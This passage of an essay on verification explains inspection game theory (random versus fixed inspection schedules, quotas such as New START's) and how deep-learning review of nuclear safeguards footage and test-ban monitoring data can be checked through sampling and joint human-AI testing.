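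Suppose a state could cheat in either of two quarters of the year. As in the earlier deterrence example, it gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 4 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it complies. A visit in the quarter when the state cheats always exposes the violation. If the inspector always comes in the first quarter, the state cheats in the second and gains 1.

Now suppose the inspector tosses a coin each quarter and visits on heads. The chance of a visit is always 0.5, so cheating is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 and the state does better by complying. Any chance of a visit above 0.2 would also deter cheating. The inspector can publish this rule as long as the result of each toss stays secret.

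The game changes if the treaty allows exactly one visit. Once the inspector has come, the state knows that it can cheat safely. Let q be the chance that the visit comes in the first quarter, with the inspector coming in the second quarter otherwise. The state has two ways to cheat:

- If it cheats at once, its average gain is (1 − q) − 4q, or 1 − 5q.
- If it waits and cheats only after the visit is over, its average gain is q.

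No value of q removes both temptations. The inspector's best choice is q = 1/6, which still leaves the state an average gain of 1/6. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of RAND analysed games of this kind in which a limited number of inspections are spread over a longer period. In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that inspectors do better if they announce their random rule in advance and commit to it. Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues later applied inspection games to nuclear safeguards, where measurement errors can also cause false alarms.

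A fixed quota like New START's 18 inspections a year therefore has a weakness in theory, because a party can wait until the other side has used them all. This matters little for a hidden missile, which will still be there when the next year's inspections begin, but more for a violation that can be finished before then. A treaty could avoid the problem by fixing the average number of inspections and leaving each year's number to chance, if the host could accept occasional years with many inspections.

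Real visits also sometimes miss violations. If each visit had only a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the coin-tossing inspector would catch a cheat 25% of the time, which is just enough to deter cheating when the loss is 4 but not when it is 1.

The test ban treaty does not allow random inspections, because a member must first request one about a particular event. But the IDC could strengthen its review of data by having analysts search randomly chosen hours by hand. A state planning a test could not then know whether its hour would be searched. The effect would be small unless analysts could search a substantial share of the hours.

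### Cameras in nuclear plants

Nuclear safeguards combine several of these checks. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) noted in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that the IAEA was interested in using deep learning to review surveillance data. The agency now says AI has made that review faster, and the tool built for Euratom leaves inspectors only 2% of events to check by hand.

Suppose the software overlooks footage of someone moving a container of nuclear material. Inspectors who return to the plant can still count the containers, check the seals and measure the material. If some is missing, they can discover the loss without the footage, then check the recordings to find out when it happened. Inspections can therefore catch a violation that the software missed, although a late discovery may give other states less time to respond. A nuclear test, by contrast, is over in an instant, so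 inspectors who arrive later can only look for its traces.

The regular visits also make it easier for inspectors to sample the events the software discarded. If a tool discarded 9,800 of 10,000 events, inspectors could review 300 of the discarded ones at random. If none of those mattered, they could be 95% confident that the tool had wrongly discarded fewer than 98 events, or 1% of the 9,800. To be equally confident that it had wrongly discarded fewer than ten, they would have to review about 2,540. Small samples therefore give only weak support for the Joint Research Centre's assurance that its tool still catches everything that matters.

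This combination is strong because the inspectors know where the material should be. It offers no protection against a plant the state has never declared, which has no cameras or routine visits.

### Testing the checks together

Testing the software and the analysts separately would not show how well they work as a team. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues that evaluators should test people and AI together and should not rely on average performance, which can hide rare but severe failures.

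The IDC could insert recordings of known explosions into ordinary data and randomly assign its analysts to three groups. One would work from an automatic list of events that included the explosions, one from a list that omitted them, and one without a list. If analysts found 70% of the explosions without a list but only 40% with the incomplete list, the list would be making them more likely to miss what the software missed. About 40 trials in each of these two groups would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. If the two rates were the same, human review would be a much more independent check than the Sandia experiments suggest.

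Factories that make medical isotopes could provide a regular test of radionuclide stations, because they release some of the same xenon as a nuclear explosion. The CTBTO could use the factories' release records to measure how often its stations detect a release of a given size. It could then compare those results with seismic detection of mining blasts in the same regions, to see whether the two networks tend to miss events in the same places.

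For inspections, the most useful figures from Namibia would be how many planted sites the inspectors found and how often they reported evidence that nobody had planted. If they found two-thirds of the sites, then a real inspection with the same success rate that found nothing would cut the odds of a violation only to a third of their earlier level. A government with strong evidence from elsewhere could reasonably remain suspicious.
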